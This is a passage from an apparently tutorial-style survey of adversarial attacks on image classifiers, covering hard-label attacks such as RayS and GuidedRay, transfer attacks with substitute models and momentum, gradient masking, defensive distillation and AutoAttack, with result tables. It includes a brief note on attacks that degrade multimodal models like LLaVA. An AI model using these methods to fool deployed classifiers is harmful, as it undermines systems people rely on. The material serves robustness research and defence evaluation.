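On ResNet-50, Sign-OPT's median L2 distance was 3.0 after 30,000 queries, compared with 16.8 for OPT and 17.4 for the Boundary Attack. After 160,000 queries, Sign-OPT's median was 1.2, slightly below the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack's 1.5. Cheng and colleagues found Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump about equally efficient on small images.

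Their figure for the Boundary Attack is hard to reconcile with the figure of 2.7 after only 20,000 queries in the HopSkipJump tests. Both sets of tests used a 50-layer ResNet and ImageNet photographs, but the starting images and the code differed, and such differences can evidently change a result severalfold.

### RayS: directions made of plus and minus ones

Sign-OPT mainly minimises L2 distance. Under an L∞ budget, FGSM and PGD usually change nearly every pixel value by the maximum allowed, either up or down. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) therefore searches only directions whose entries are all +1 or −1, and does so without estimating a gradient.

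RayS starts with a direction whose entries are all +1 and tries flipping the signs of blocks of entries. The blocks start large and halve in size each round. After each flip, RayS uses one query to test the new direction at the shortest distance found so far. If the label is correct, RayS undoes the flip and moves on. If the label is wrong, RayS finds the new, shorter distance by bisection. RayS has no step sizes to tune.

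Chen and Gu attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs on ResNet-50 with a budget of 0.05, about 13 levels, and a limit of 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 14.2% | 1,345 | 656 |
| Sign-OPT | 36.0% | 3,104 | 2,434 |
| HopSkipJump | 19.9% | 750 | 183 |
| RayS | 99.8% | 574 | 296 |

As with SimBA in the previous section, HopSkipJump's low median covers only the successful attacks, which here are the easiest fifth of the images. Its success rate is also suspiciously low, because in its developers' tests on the same kind of network, the median L∞ distance was 0.017 after 5,000 queries, which puts well over half the images within the budget.

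The score-based Square Attack averaged 73 queries on ResNet-50 with the same budget and query limit, so withholding the scores raised the average about eightfold. This slows an attacker, but a few hundred queries are still practical.

Chen and Gu also used RayS to check defences on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy under an L∞ budget of 0.031, about 8 levels. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness. The last three rows are methods whose developers had claimed better results.

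| Training method | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, Carlini–Wagner loss | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 51.5% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 56.3% | 55.3% | 57.3% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.1% | 57.9% | 42.5% |
| Feature scattering | 70.4% | 54.8% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3% | 68.9% | 46.9% |

On the first two networks, RayS did slightly worse than PGD, as expected of an attack with less information. On the other three it did much better, and the network that looked strongest under PGD was weaker than one trained with ordinary adversarial training. Chen and Gu attribute this to PGD's use of cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct class. That probability can be the same for two images even though only one of them has another class with a high probability and is close to being mislabelled. RayS measures this closeness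 directly, as the distance to the decision boundary.

### Adding a substitute model's gradient

An attacker who also has a substitute model similar to the target can use its gradient as a prior, or first guess at the right direction. Ma and colleagues add such priors to Sign-OPT. They find the substitute's boundary along the current direction and, at that point, compute how the distance to the boundary would change with the direction. This step requires no queries to the target.

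It is hard to decide how much to trust the prior. Prior-Sign-OPT, the simpler version, tests the prior with a yes-or-no query and gives it the same weight as each random direction, which wastes a good prior. For an image of 3,072 values, 200 random directions give an expected cosine similarity of 0.20. If one of the 200 were a perfect prior, the similarity would fall to 0.07, because the other 199 would add only noise.

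Prior-OPT solves this by combining the random directions into one and measuring the actual slope along that direction and along each prior. The measurements need only a few bisections, and a useless prior gets a weight close to zero. Even a mediocre prior can help on a large image. By the formula above, a prior with a cosine similarity of 0.1 would be as useful as about 2,400 yes-or-no queries on the pepper photograph.

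The table gives the mean L2 distance for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, apparently for untargeted attacks.

| Target | Queries | Sign-OPT, no substitute | Prior-OPT, one | Prior-OPT, two | Prior-OPT, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 1,000 | 37.2 | 18.4 | 17.4 | 15.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 10,000 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 1,000 | 86.4 | 69.4 | 41.2 | 37.7 |
| Swin Transformer | 10,000 | 9.9 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 2.6 |

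One substitute model, apparently ResNet-50, more than halved the final distance on ResNet-101 but hardly changed it on the Swin Transformer. ResNet-50 is closely related to ResNet-101 but very different in design from the Swin Transformer. Adding a second substitute, apparently one with transformer layers, halved the distance on the Swin Transformer.

An earlier hybrid attack called SQBA did better than Prior-OPT in very short untargeted attacks on a vision transformer, although Ma and colleagues say that Prior-OPT significantly outperforms every other method in untargeted attacks. After 1,000 queries, SQBA had reached a mean distance of 12.9 with one substitute, while Prior-OPT was at 26.5 with two. By 5,000 queries, Prior-OPT had overtaken SQBA, at 4.9 compared with 6.2.

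### Why targeted attacks remain expensive

A targeted attack usually starts from a photograph of the target class, which may look nothing like the original, and the image must stay in that class throughout. Chen and colleagues suggest that an arbitrary starting photograph can also lead HopSkipJump to a poor local minimum. After 20,000 queries on ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median L∞ distance was about 2 levels for untargeted attacks and 23 for targeted ones.

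Substitutes help much less here. The table gives Ma and colleagues' mean L2 distances for targeted attacks on the vision transformer, with two substitutes for each hybrid method.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 55.9 | 23.8 | 8.3 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT | 53.9 | 20.7 | 7.5 |
| Prior-OPT | 53.4 | 24.7 | 12.7 |

Prior-OPT, the better method for untargeted attacks, performed worse than plain Sign-OPT. One problem with targeted attacks is that a direction leading to the target class in one model may lead to a different class in another. Ma and colleagues then have to choose a new target class for the substitute model before computing its gradient, and that gradient may be a poor guide.

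*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) argues that attacks spend many of their early queries studying the boundary too soon. While the image is still far from the original, it has plenty of room to move without losing the target label, so knowing the boundary's exact shape helps little. The paper's attack therefore first moves the image closer by other means, including a search over local patches that uses the edges in the pictures, and then uses boundary methods for the final refinement.

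Even finding a starting direction is hard when directions consist only of plus and minus ones. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) took the difference between a photograph of the target class and the original, and kept only the sign of each value. Moving along the resulting direction reached the target class in 39% of cases on CIFAR-10 but only 10% on ImageNet. When the photograph came from some other class, the ImageNet success rate was 0.5%.

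GuidedRay increases the chances of finding a direction that works by rotating, cropping or recolouring the target photograph, or adding noise to it. Each variant yields a new direction, which the attack tests with one query. Once a direction works, RayS's search shortens the distance from the original image. The table compares GuidedRay's targeted success rates with HopSkipJump's.

| Test | L∞ budget | HopSkipJump, 1,000 queries | GuidedRay, 1,000 queries | HopSkipJump, 5,000 queries | GuidedRay, 5,000 queries |
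|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 8.7% | 31.3% | 51.8% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | 1.4% | 5.3% | 16.6% | 30.4% |
| ImageNet | 0.2 | 18.3% | 24.6% | 35.5% | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.03 | 1.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 5.7% |

CIFAR-100 has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, which makes any particular class harder to reach. On ImageNet, GuidedRay failed on most images even though the budget was 51 levels, more than three times Corbino's. With 30 photographs of the target class instead of one, its success rate after 5,000 queries rose to 77.4%, so an attacker can partly make up for fewer queries by collecting more photographs.

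Larger images require more queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) notes that attacks relying on queries alone lose efficiency rapidly as the number of dimensions grows. The formula √(2n/πd) explains this for methods that estimate a direction from yes-or-no answers, since an image with four times as many values needs four times as many queries for an equally accurate estimate.

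## Transfer attacks: using a substitute model

An adversarial image computed on one network often fools another that someone trained separately. This property, transferability, lets an attacker work on a substitute model whose weights they know. The procedure has three steps:

1. Obtain a substitute by downloading a model for the same task, training one on similar images or training one on the target's answers.
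2. Run a gradient attack, such as FGSM or PGD, on the substitute.
3. Submit the finished image to the target.

An attacker who downloads a substitute model doesn't need to query the target until the last step. But the attack succeeds only if the target responds to the perturbation in much the same way as the substitute.

### Training a substitute on the target's labels

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST images, and the service trained a network that they couldn't inspect. The network had an accuracy of 94.97% and returned only a label for each image, so the attack couldn't have used scores, though later sources disagree about this.

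The attacker in this scenario has no large collection of labelled images. In one version, the researchers started with 100 digits that they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, and repeated four operations:

1. Submit the images to the target and record its labels.
2. Train the substitute on the labelled images.
3. Make a new image from each existing one by taking a small sign step along the gradient of the substitute's output for the recorded label.
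4. Add the new images to the collection.

The new images lie in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, so the target's labels for them help the substitute copy the target's decision boundary. Papernot and colleagues also tried choosing images with random noise, but the substitutes learned little from them.

Each round doubles the collection, so six rounds turn 100 images into 6,400. The substitute trained on them classified only 67.0% of MNIST test images correctly. A second substitute, started from 150 MNIST images, reached 81.2%. The researchers then ran FGSM on both with a budget of 0.3, about 77 levels out of 255. MetaMind's network mislabelled 78.7% of the images made on the first substitute and 84.2% of those made on the second. These figures include the network's ordinary mistakes, which affect about 5% of clean images.

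A more accurate substitute did not always produce examples that transferred better. In a test on traffic signs, examples made on a substitute with 60.1% accuracy transferred at least as well as those made on two others with 71.4%.

Papernot and colleagues also used logistic regression as a substitute for classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, which mislabelled 96.2% and 88.9% of the adversarial examples respectively. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extends the method to any type of classifier and reduces queries by expanding only a random sample of images in later rounds. Starting with 100 images, doubling the set in three rounds and then adding 400 images in each of three more takes 2,000 queries, compared with 6,400 if the set doubles in all six rounds.

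### Untargeted and targeted transfer on ImageNet

In the MetaMind test, the researchers chose the target's training data themselves, and the images were small. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues tested transfer between five ImageNet networks: three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They used 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly. For targeted attacks, they chose target labels with meanings far from the correct ones.

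The table gives success rates on networks that the attack had not used. The third column is the root-mean-square change per value, in levels out of 255.

| Goal | Substitutes | Typical change | Success on another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | one | 23–24 | 61–95% |
| Targeted | one | 23–24 | 0–4% |
| Untargeted | four | 17–18 | 94–100% |
| Targeted | four | 30–31 | 11–46% |

A targeted example has to reach the region of one particular class in both networks, and a single substitute almost never achieved this.

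Using an ensemble of substitutes helped with both goals. Liu and colleagues averaged the four networks' probabilities and optimised the image against that average. The targeted perturbations were also larger than those made on a single substitute, but enlarging the single-substitute perturbations had not helped, so the improvement came from the ensemble.

All these changes are large. A typical change of 23 levels exceeds the maximum Corbino allowed on the peppers. Liu and colleagues also made much smaller perturbations that fooled the substitute but transferred poorly.

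They then submitted 400 adversarial images to Clarifai, which they had not queried to build the attack. Clarifai mislabelled most of the untargeted ones. According to Ilyas and colleagues, 18% of the targeted examples made with the ensemble transferred. Clarifai used different labels from ImageNet, so the researchers had to judge whether an answer was close to the target. For example, when they altered a photograph of rose hips towards "stupa", a Buddhist monument, Clarifai's labels included "Buddha" and "temple".

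### Printed photographs and a phone app

Kurakin and colleagues showed that a transferred perturbation can still work after the image is printed. They printed clean and adversarial pictures and viewed them through TensorFlow Camera Demo, a phone app that recognises images using a different model from the one they had attacked. The app recognised a clean print of a washing machine as "washer" but mislabelled the adversarial prints. They tested a few pictures and did not measure a success rate, so the demonstration shows only that such an attack is possible.

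They measured how well perturbations survive printing when the model stays the same. They printed images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, cropped the photos automatically and classified them with Inception v3, the network they had attacked. The table gives Inception v3's accuracy on randomly chosen images with a perturbation budget of 16 levels. Each attack used its own set of 102 images.

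| Attack | Original files | Photographs of prints |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| BIM | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| BIM towards the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% |

The attack that was most effective on the original image files became the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns, which a printer and a camera destroy more easily.

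### Fitting the substitute too closely

A similar reversal can occur when the model changes instead of the image. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) used Inception v3 as the substitute and compared untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all the tested networks classified correctly. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels, and the iterative ones took ten steps.

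| Attack | Inception v3 (substitute) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| BIM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| BIM with momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

BIM succeeded more often than FGSM on the substitute but less often on the other three networks, and its success rate on those three fell as it took more steps. Dong and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Here the substitute corresponds to the training data, and BIM can reach a maximum of the loss that exists only in that network.

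Liu and colleagues found a possible example of a quirk specific to one network. They plotted the labels that five networks gave to images around one photograph. Within the region that VGG-16 labeled correctly, there was a small hole where it gave a wrong label. The other four networks had no such hole, so a perturbation that moves the image into it fools only VGG-16.

BIM can transfer better than FGSM. With Inception-ResNet v2 as the substitute, BIM fooled Inception v3 on 37.8% of the images and FGSM on 32.6%.

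Momentum is one remedy. At each step, the attack adds the new gradient to a running total and follows the sign of that total:

gₖ₊₁ = μ · gₖ + ∇ₓL(xₖ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₖ, y)‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁)

Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm (the sum of its absolute values) prevents an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. The factor μ controls how much of the old total remains. Transfer worked best with μ near 1, which gives all past gradients nearly equal weight.

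Suppose the scaled derivatives for one pixel value are 0.5, −0.4 and 0.5 in three successive steps. BIM moves the value up, down and up again, for a net change of one step. With μ = 1, the momentum attack uses the running totals 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6, which are all positive, so it moves the value up three times. The momentum attack follows directions that persist over several steps, which are less likely to depend on a quirk of the substitute at one point.

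With momentum, fewer steps in the example cancel, so the perturbation has a larger L2 norm within the same L∞ budget. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this may also help it transfer.

### Input transformations and ensembles

Another remedy is to compute the gradient on altered copies of the image. The perturbation then has to work on all the copies, which tends to make it less dependent on exact pixel positions or values. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, tested four such transformations with ResNet-34 as the substitute. Each attack took ten steps with a budget of 8/255, half that of Dong and colleagues. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the models classified correctly. Of the four target models, ViT-S and Swin-T are transformers and the other two are convolutional networks.

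| Momentum attack with | Inception v3 | VGG-16 | ViT-S | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 36.8% | 47.2% | 17.4% | 25.9% |
| Shifted copies | 34.1% | 46.9% | 18.5% | 23.5% |
| Randomly resized copies | 54.9% | 64.4% | 26.9% | 35.9% |
| Copies with scaled pixel values | 52.6% | 60.3% | 21.3% | 33.4% |
| Copies mixed with other images | 63.0% | 71.7% | 27.6% | 40.6% |

Shifting had almost no effect, while mixing in other images raised success on every target by more than half.

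An attacker can use several substitute networks at once instead of varying the image. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three networks and attacked the average using momentum. This fooled a network outside the ensemble, Inception v3, on 87.9% of the images, compared with 69.8% for the best single substitute. Averaging the probabilities gave 83.3%, and averaging the losses gave 81.9%. Momentum contributed much of the success, since attacking the same ensemble with BIM, which doesn't use momentum, gave 72.1%.

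Adversarially trained networks were harder to fool. Attacks using six substitute models, including two other adversarially trained networks, fooled them on 23–40% of the images. Dong and colleagues used attacks of this kind to win both the untargeted and the targeted attack contests at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference.

### Success rates in 2025

Tao and colleagues also compared newer attacks under the same settings. The table gives the attacks' untargeted success rates with ViT-S as the substitute. AdaNCS, the variant that transferred best, samples points around the current image to find a direction that works across the neighbourhood. It also replaces the sign function with a separate scaling for each pixel value, based on past gradients.

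| Target | Momentum attack | AdaNCS |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (substitute) | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| ConViT-B | 41.4% | 70.8% |
| Swin-T | 38.3% | 62.0% |
| MobileNet v2 | 35.9% | 55.0% |
| VGG-16 | 32.1% | 53.6% |
| Inception v3 | 30.6% | 49.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 29.9% | 50.9% |
| Visformer-S | 24.0% | 48.1% |

Even the best attack failed on about half the images for several targets, although it almost always fooled the substitute. ConViT-B and Swin-T, the two easiest targets, use transformer layers, as ViT-S does. But Visformer-S, the hardest target, uses them too, so a similar design does not reliably predict whether an attack will transfer.

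In a timing test on ResNet-34, AdaNCS took 279 seconds, while the momentum attack took 21. AdaNCS also changed the images more within the same L∞ budget. Tao and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet Inception distance, which is higher when the statistics of two sets of images differ more. For examples made on ResNet-34, the distance was 11.7 for BIM, 30.3 for the momentum attack and 63.5 for AdaNCS. Some of the progress in transfer may therefore come from larger changes that the budget doesn't restrict.

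Results on ImageNet may not carry over to other tasks. Tao and colleagues used ResNet-34 as the substitute model to attack classifiers of Chinese traffic signs. AdaNCS fooled VGG-16 on 41.5% of the images but ResNet-101 on only 15.5%. The momentum attack fooled them on 23.9% and 8.2%, respectively.

Tao and colleagues also attacked two multimodal models that answer questions about pictures. On a test of reading text in images, their attack reduced LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 47.3% to 18.5% and PrismVLM's from 56.9% to 21.5%. These were white-box attacks that used the models' own gradients, so the figures are not transfer rates.

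### Why adversarial examples transfer

A linear approximation shows what a perturbation needs in order to transfer. It raises the target's loss by about

‖δ‖₂ · ‖g‖₂ · cos θ

Here g is the target's input gradient and θ is the angle between g and the perturbation δ. The attack therefore works best when the target's loss is steep and the substitute's gradient points in a similar direction to the target's. Idika and Akturk credit a 2019 study by Demontis and others with identifying both factors and a third, how much the loss varies from point to point.

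Goodfellow and colleagues gave a linear explanation for transfer. If networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, a perturbation that lines up with one network's weights will also line up with another's. Papernot and colleagues found that their substitutes' gradients were correlated with the target's. But Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles on ImageNet, and concluded that the explanation fails there.

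A perturbation may transfer even if it is almost at right angles to the target model's gradient. The pepper perturbation could have an L2 length of up to 24.7. With a cosine similarity of only 0.05 to the target's gradient, it would raise the loss as much as a perfectly aligned perturbation of length 1.2, slightly less than the panda perturbation's length of about 1.5. This assumes that the loss is roughly linear over that distance, which is doubtful for trained networks, but it suggests why transfer attacks tend to need larger perturbations than white-box attacks.

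Liu and colleagues proposed instead that the networks have similar decision boundaries. In their plots of the images around one photograph, the region with the correct label had a similar outline in all five networks. In every network, moving the image along VGG-16's gradient took it out of that region sooner than moving it in a random direction.

When two networks both mislabelled an example made on VGG-16, they gave it the same wrong label in 12–40% of cases, although 999 wrong labels were possible. This fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which networks trained on similar data learn the same fragile features. A perturbation that imitates the features of another class would push every network that uses them towards that class. However, similar weights could also produce the same mistakes, so this agreement doesn't show which account is right.

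The relabelling experiment by Crawford and colleagues is a better test, because examples designed not to fool other copies of the attacked network taught a new network almost nothing. The shared-features account predicts this link between transfer and useful information, while the linear account gives no reason to expect it.

A single gradient step fools networks with random weights, but if two such networks have independent weights, a step computed on one has no reason to fool the other. Near-linearity can make each network vulnerable on its own, but transfer requires the networks to have learned something in common. They could have learned similar weighted sums, so explaining transfer by shared learning is compatible with explaining vulnerability by near-linearity.

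### How the test setup changes the success rate

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, warn that researchers have no standard way to evaluate transfer attacks, which can make comparisons unfair. The choice of substitute alone makes a large difference. In the tests of Tao and colleagues, the momentum attack had these success rates on Swin-T:

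| Substitute | Success on Swin-T |
|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 17.5% |
| VGG-16 | 23.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 25.9% |
| ViT-S | 38.3% |
| Visformer-S | 40.5% |

A researcher who tries all five substitutes and reports only the best result would get a figure more than double the lowest without improving the attack. A real attacker who can't query the target has to choose a substitute without seeing these results. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) similarly notes that in untargeted tests, a well-chosen substitute can produce a high success rate and make an attack seem more transferable than it is. As a stricter check, it also tests targeted attacks at budgets of 16/255 and 4/255.

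A substitute with the same design as the target can also inflate an attack's success rate. Papernot and colleagues trained nine substitutes for their own digit classifier. Examples made on the substitute that shared the classifier's architecture fooled the classifier 75.7% of the time, while examples made on the other eight fooled it between 43.5% and 66.0% of the time.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared adversarially trained and ordinary substitutes on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and concluded that the adversarially trained ones make better substitutes. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by robustness and found no consistent relationship between robustness and transfer. The two results are compatible because the second paper compared defended networks with each other, not with undefended ones.

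The measured transfer rate also depends on which test images are counted. Dong and colleagues' FGSM examples fooled Inception v3, the substitute, on 72.3% of the photographs and Inception v4 on 28.2%. Counting only the examples that fooled the substitute could have raised the transfer rate to as much as 39%.

Kurakin and colleagues used a similar filter in their printing experiment, selecting images that the network classified correctly before the attack and misclassified with a probability of at least 0.8 afterwards. With FGSM at 16 levels, the network's accuracy on the photographed prints was 5.1% for the selected images, compared with 36.4% for random ones. With BIM, accuracy was higher for the selected images (60.0%) than for random ones (49.0%). Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks often reach such high confidence through fine adjustments that don't survive printing.

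## White-box and black-box attacks compared

Access to the gradient mainly lets an attacker use far fewer queries to the model. Against an ordinary network, an attacker who sees only labels can usually find an untargeted adversarial perturbation about as small as a gradient attack would. Success falls sharply only when the attacker can't query the target at all.

The table gives figures for the four families, all for untargeted attacks on ImageNet networks. Only rows with the same letter are comparable, because the networks, photographs and limits differ between tests. Changes are in levels out of 255.

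| Test | Attack | Needs from the target | Model calls | Change per value | Success | Needs usable gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | DeepFool (gradient-based) | weights | 44 | 0.07 | – | yes |
| A | Carlini–Wagner (gradient-based) | weights | 32,000 | 0.12 | – | yes |
| A | Boundary Attack (decision-based) | labels | 1,200,000 | 0.08 | – | no |
| B | Square Attack (score-based) | scores | 73 | up to 13 | 100% | no |
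| B | RayS (decision-based) | labels | 574 | up to 13 | 99.8% | no |
| C | BIM with momentum (gradient-based) | weights | 20 | up to 16 | 100% | yes |
| C | The same images on other networks (transfer-based) | nothing | 0 | up to 16 | 36–49% | the substitute's only |

In test A, Brendel and colleagues compared attacks on ResNet-50. These attacks look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so the table gives the typical size of that change instead of a success rate. Test B combines results from two papers on attacks against a ResNet-50, with the same L∞ budget and a limit of 10,000 queries. In test C, Dong and colleagues made adversarial images using Inception v3 and then tested them on three other networks.

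In test A, the Boundary Attack made about 27,000 times as many calls as DeepFool and produced a perturbation of nearly the same size. In test B, hiding the scores increased the number of calls by a factor of only eight, because an attacker who may use 13 levels doesn't have to locate the boundary precisely. In test C, the attacker got no feedback from the target, and at least half of the images failed to fool it.

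Access to the gradient helps more in targeted attacks than in untargeted ones. MathWorks got a network to classify its retriever image as a "great white shark" in 30 gradient steps, with a perturbation limit of 5 levels. NES, which uses scores, needed a median of 11,550 queries with a limit of 13 levels. GuidedRay, which uses labels, still failed on most ImageNet photographs after 5,000 queries with a limit of 51 levels. The three tests used different networks and images, but those differences are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

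A gradient helps an attacker only if it points towards a wrong label. Many defences have made the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples, an effect called gradient masking. Score-based attacks that estimate a gradient, such as ZOO and NES, can fail for the same reason. Brendel and colleagues note that some robust training methods make the scores almost constant in a region around each image, with a sharp change at the region's edge.

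### Defensive distillation

The standard example of gradient masking is defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and others proposed in 2016. It uses a softmax with an extra number T, the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₖ/T))

The defender proceeds in three steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, at a high temperature.
2. Train a second network of the same design on the teacher's probabilities, at the same temperature.
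3. Put the second network into use with T set back to 1.

The toy classifier with logits of 3, 1 and 0 shows the effect of the last step.

| Logits | T | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 10 | 0.391, 0.320, 0.289 |
| 30, 10, 0 | 10 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 |
| 30, 10, 0 | 1 | 1.000, 2 × 10⁻⁹, 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

A high temperature flattens the probabilities, so at T = 10 the network has to learn logits ten times as large to be as confident as it would be at T = 1. When the defender sets T back to 1, those large logits saturate the softmax, making one probability almost exactly 1 and the rest almost 0.

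The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the pepper logit was −0.156 for the original classifier and is now about −0.000000002. With T = 100, the pepper logit would lead by 200, so the computer would round the gradient to zero and FGSM would leave the image unchanged.

None of this moves the decision boundary, because the temperature doesn't affect which logit is largest.

According to Brendel and colleagues, the defence at first cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then ran the attacks on the logits instead of the probabilities, and the success rate returned to almost 100%. This worked because the gradient of the logits doesn't vanish when the softmax probabilities saturate.

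The Boundary Attack needed no changes because it uses only the predicted label. Brendel and colleagues ran it on ordinary and distilled networks and measured the median squared L2 distance per input value.

| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.2 × 10⁻² | failed | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | failed |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.2 × 10⁻³ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

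The squared distance on CIFAR-10 more than doubled, which means the perturbation was only about 1.5 times as long. The typical change per value rose from 0.6 to 0.9 levels. On MNIST, the perturbation was 8% longer. Brendel and colleagues conclude that distillation adds no significant robustness, which is fair given that the typical change on CIFAR-10 stayed below one level.

### Saturating networks and later cases

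Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, produced a similar effect inside the network. They started from Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples. Parts of a biological neuron act more like switches than weighted sums, and a small change in the input rarely flips a switch that is far from its threshold. So Nayebi and Ganguli added a training penalty that pushes every unit towards the flat parts of its response curve, where its output hardly changes. They increased the penalty gradually because the networks didn't train well otherwise.

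The networks never saw an adversarial example in training. The table gives their accuracy on MNIST, with FGSM at a budget of 0.25.

| Training | Convolutional, clean | Convolutional, FGSM | Sigmoid, clean | Sigmoid, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.35% | 5.62% | 97.6% | 0% |
| Adversarial (FGSM) | 99.32% | 83.83% | 92.27% | 81.71% |
| Saturating | 99.33% | 98.45% | 97.01% | 94.43% |

Nayebi and Ganguli also report that the networks resisted iterative attacks, including some that use the curvature of the loss. They attribute this robustness to flatness, meaning that the output probabilities hardly change even when an image moves a long way in pixel space.

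Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge published a comment on the paper in the same year. Brendel and colleagues cite it and describe these networks as a case of gradient masking, because saturated units make the gradient vanish and gradient attacks then fail.

The dispute is about how far the flatness extends. For example, a single sigmoid unit, which turns a weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1, might output σ(w(x − 0.5)) for one pixel value x. The label changes at x = 0.5. For a pixel at 0.7, the slope is 1.05 with w = 10 and 0.0000002 with w = 100. The larger weight makes the slope about five million times smaller, but the pixel still has to move by only 0.2 to change the label. A function that is flat across the whole perturbation budget is robust, but one that is flat near the image and drops steeply within the budget is not. The gradient at the image is almost the same in both cases,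 and an iterative attack can't find the drop if its first gradient is zero.

Such defences were common. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke seven of the defences they examined from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference, and identified "obfuscated gradients", their term for masking, as a systematic failure.

Masking can also arise by accident. According to Talluri, Li and others found in 2025 that even TRADES masks gradients at some settings of learning rate, batch size and the weight on robustness. In another case from 2025, Kassis and others re-examined diffusion-based purification, in which an image generator cleans the picture before it reaches the classifier. Earlier tests had computed the gradient through the cleaning steps incorrectly and tried too few random cleanings of each image. With both errors corrected, the defence collapsed, even in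 a version that cleaned each image several times and took a majority vote.

### When the attacker with less information wins

Comparing white-box and black-box results can expose gradient masking. Whether an adversarial example exists within the budget depends on the model and the image, and the attacker's knowledge affects only the chance of finding it. An attacker with the weights can also run any black-box attack, so the best white-box attack must succeed on every image where a black-box attack succeeds. If a black-box attack succeeds on images where the tested white-box attack fails, the model's gradients may be masked.

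If a black-box attack reduces accuracy more than a white-box attack in the same test, the white-box attack has missed some adversarial examples. The difference between the two accuracies is the minimum share of images for which it missed them. On the MNIST network that kept 59.8% accuracy against PGD and 16.7% against Square Attack, PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 43% of the images.

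White-box and black-box attacks should be compared image by image, using the same images, budget and goal. Suppose that PGD fools the classifier on images 1 to 5 out of ten, and Square Attack fools it on images 4 to 7. The accuracies of 50% and 60% don't show that Square Attack succeeded on two images where PGD failed. Together, the attacks succeeded on seven images, so the true robust accuracy is at most 30%.

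Outperforming every black-box attack doesn't prove that a white-box attack finds all the adversarial examples, because all of the attacks may have missed the same ones.

Researchers usually give the attacker full knowledge when they test a defence, because if the best white-box attack fails on an image, no attacker with less information can succeed on it within the same budget. A black-box result doesn't give this assurance, and it becomes outdated as attacks improve. The Boundary Attack of 2017 reached a median distance of 2.7 on ImageNet after 20,000 queries, while HopSkipJump reached 2.3 after 5,000 queries two years later. An unchanged model that had seemed safe with a limit of 5,000 queries would have become easier to attack in that time.

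### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, introduced by Croce and Hein in 2020, builds this comparison into a standard test. It runs four attacks:

- APGD with cross-entropy loss;
- APGD with the DLR loss;
- FAB (fast adaptive boundary), a gradient attack that looks for the smallest perturbation;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradient.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The first three make the test strong on ordinary networks, and Square Attack can still succeed if the gradients are useless. The tester doesn't choose any step sizes, so a careless choice can't weaken the attack.

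Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest more than 50 defended models. According to Talluri, in all but one case the robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

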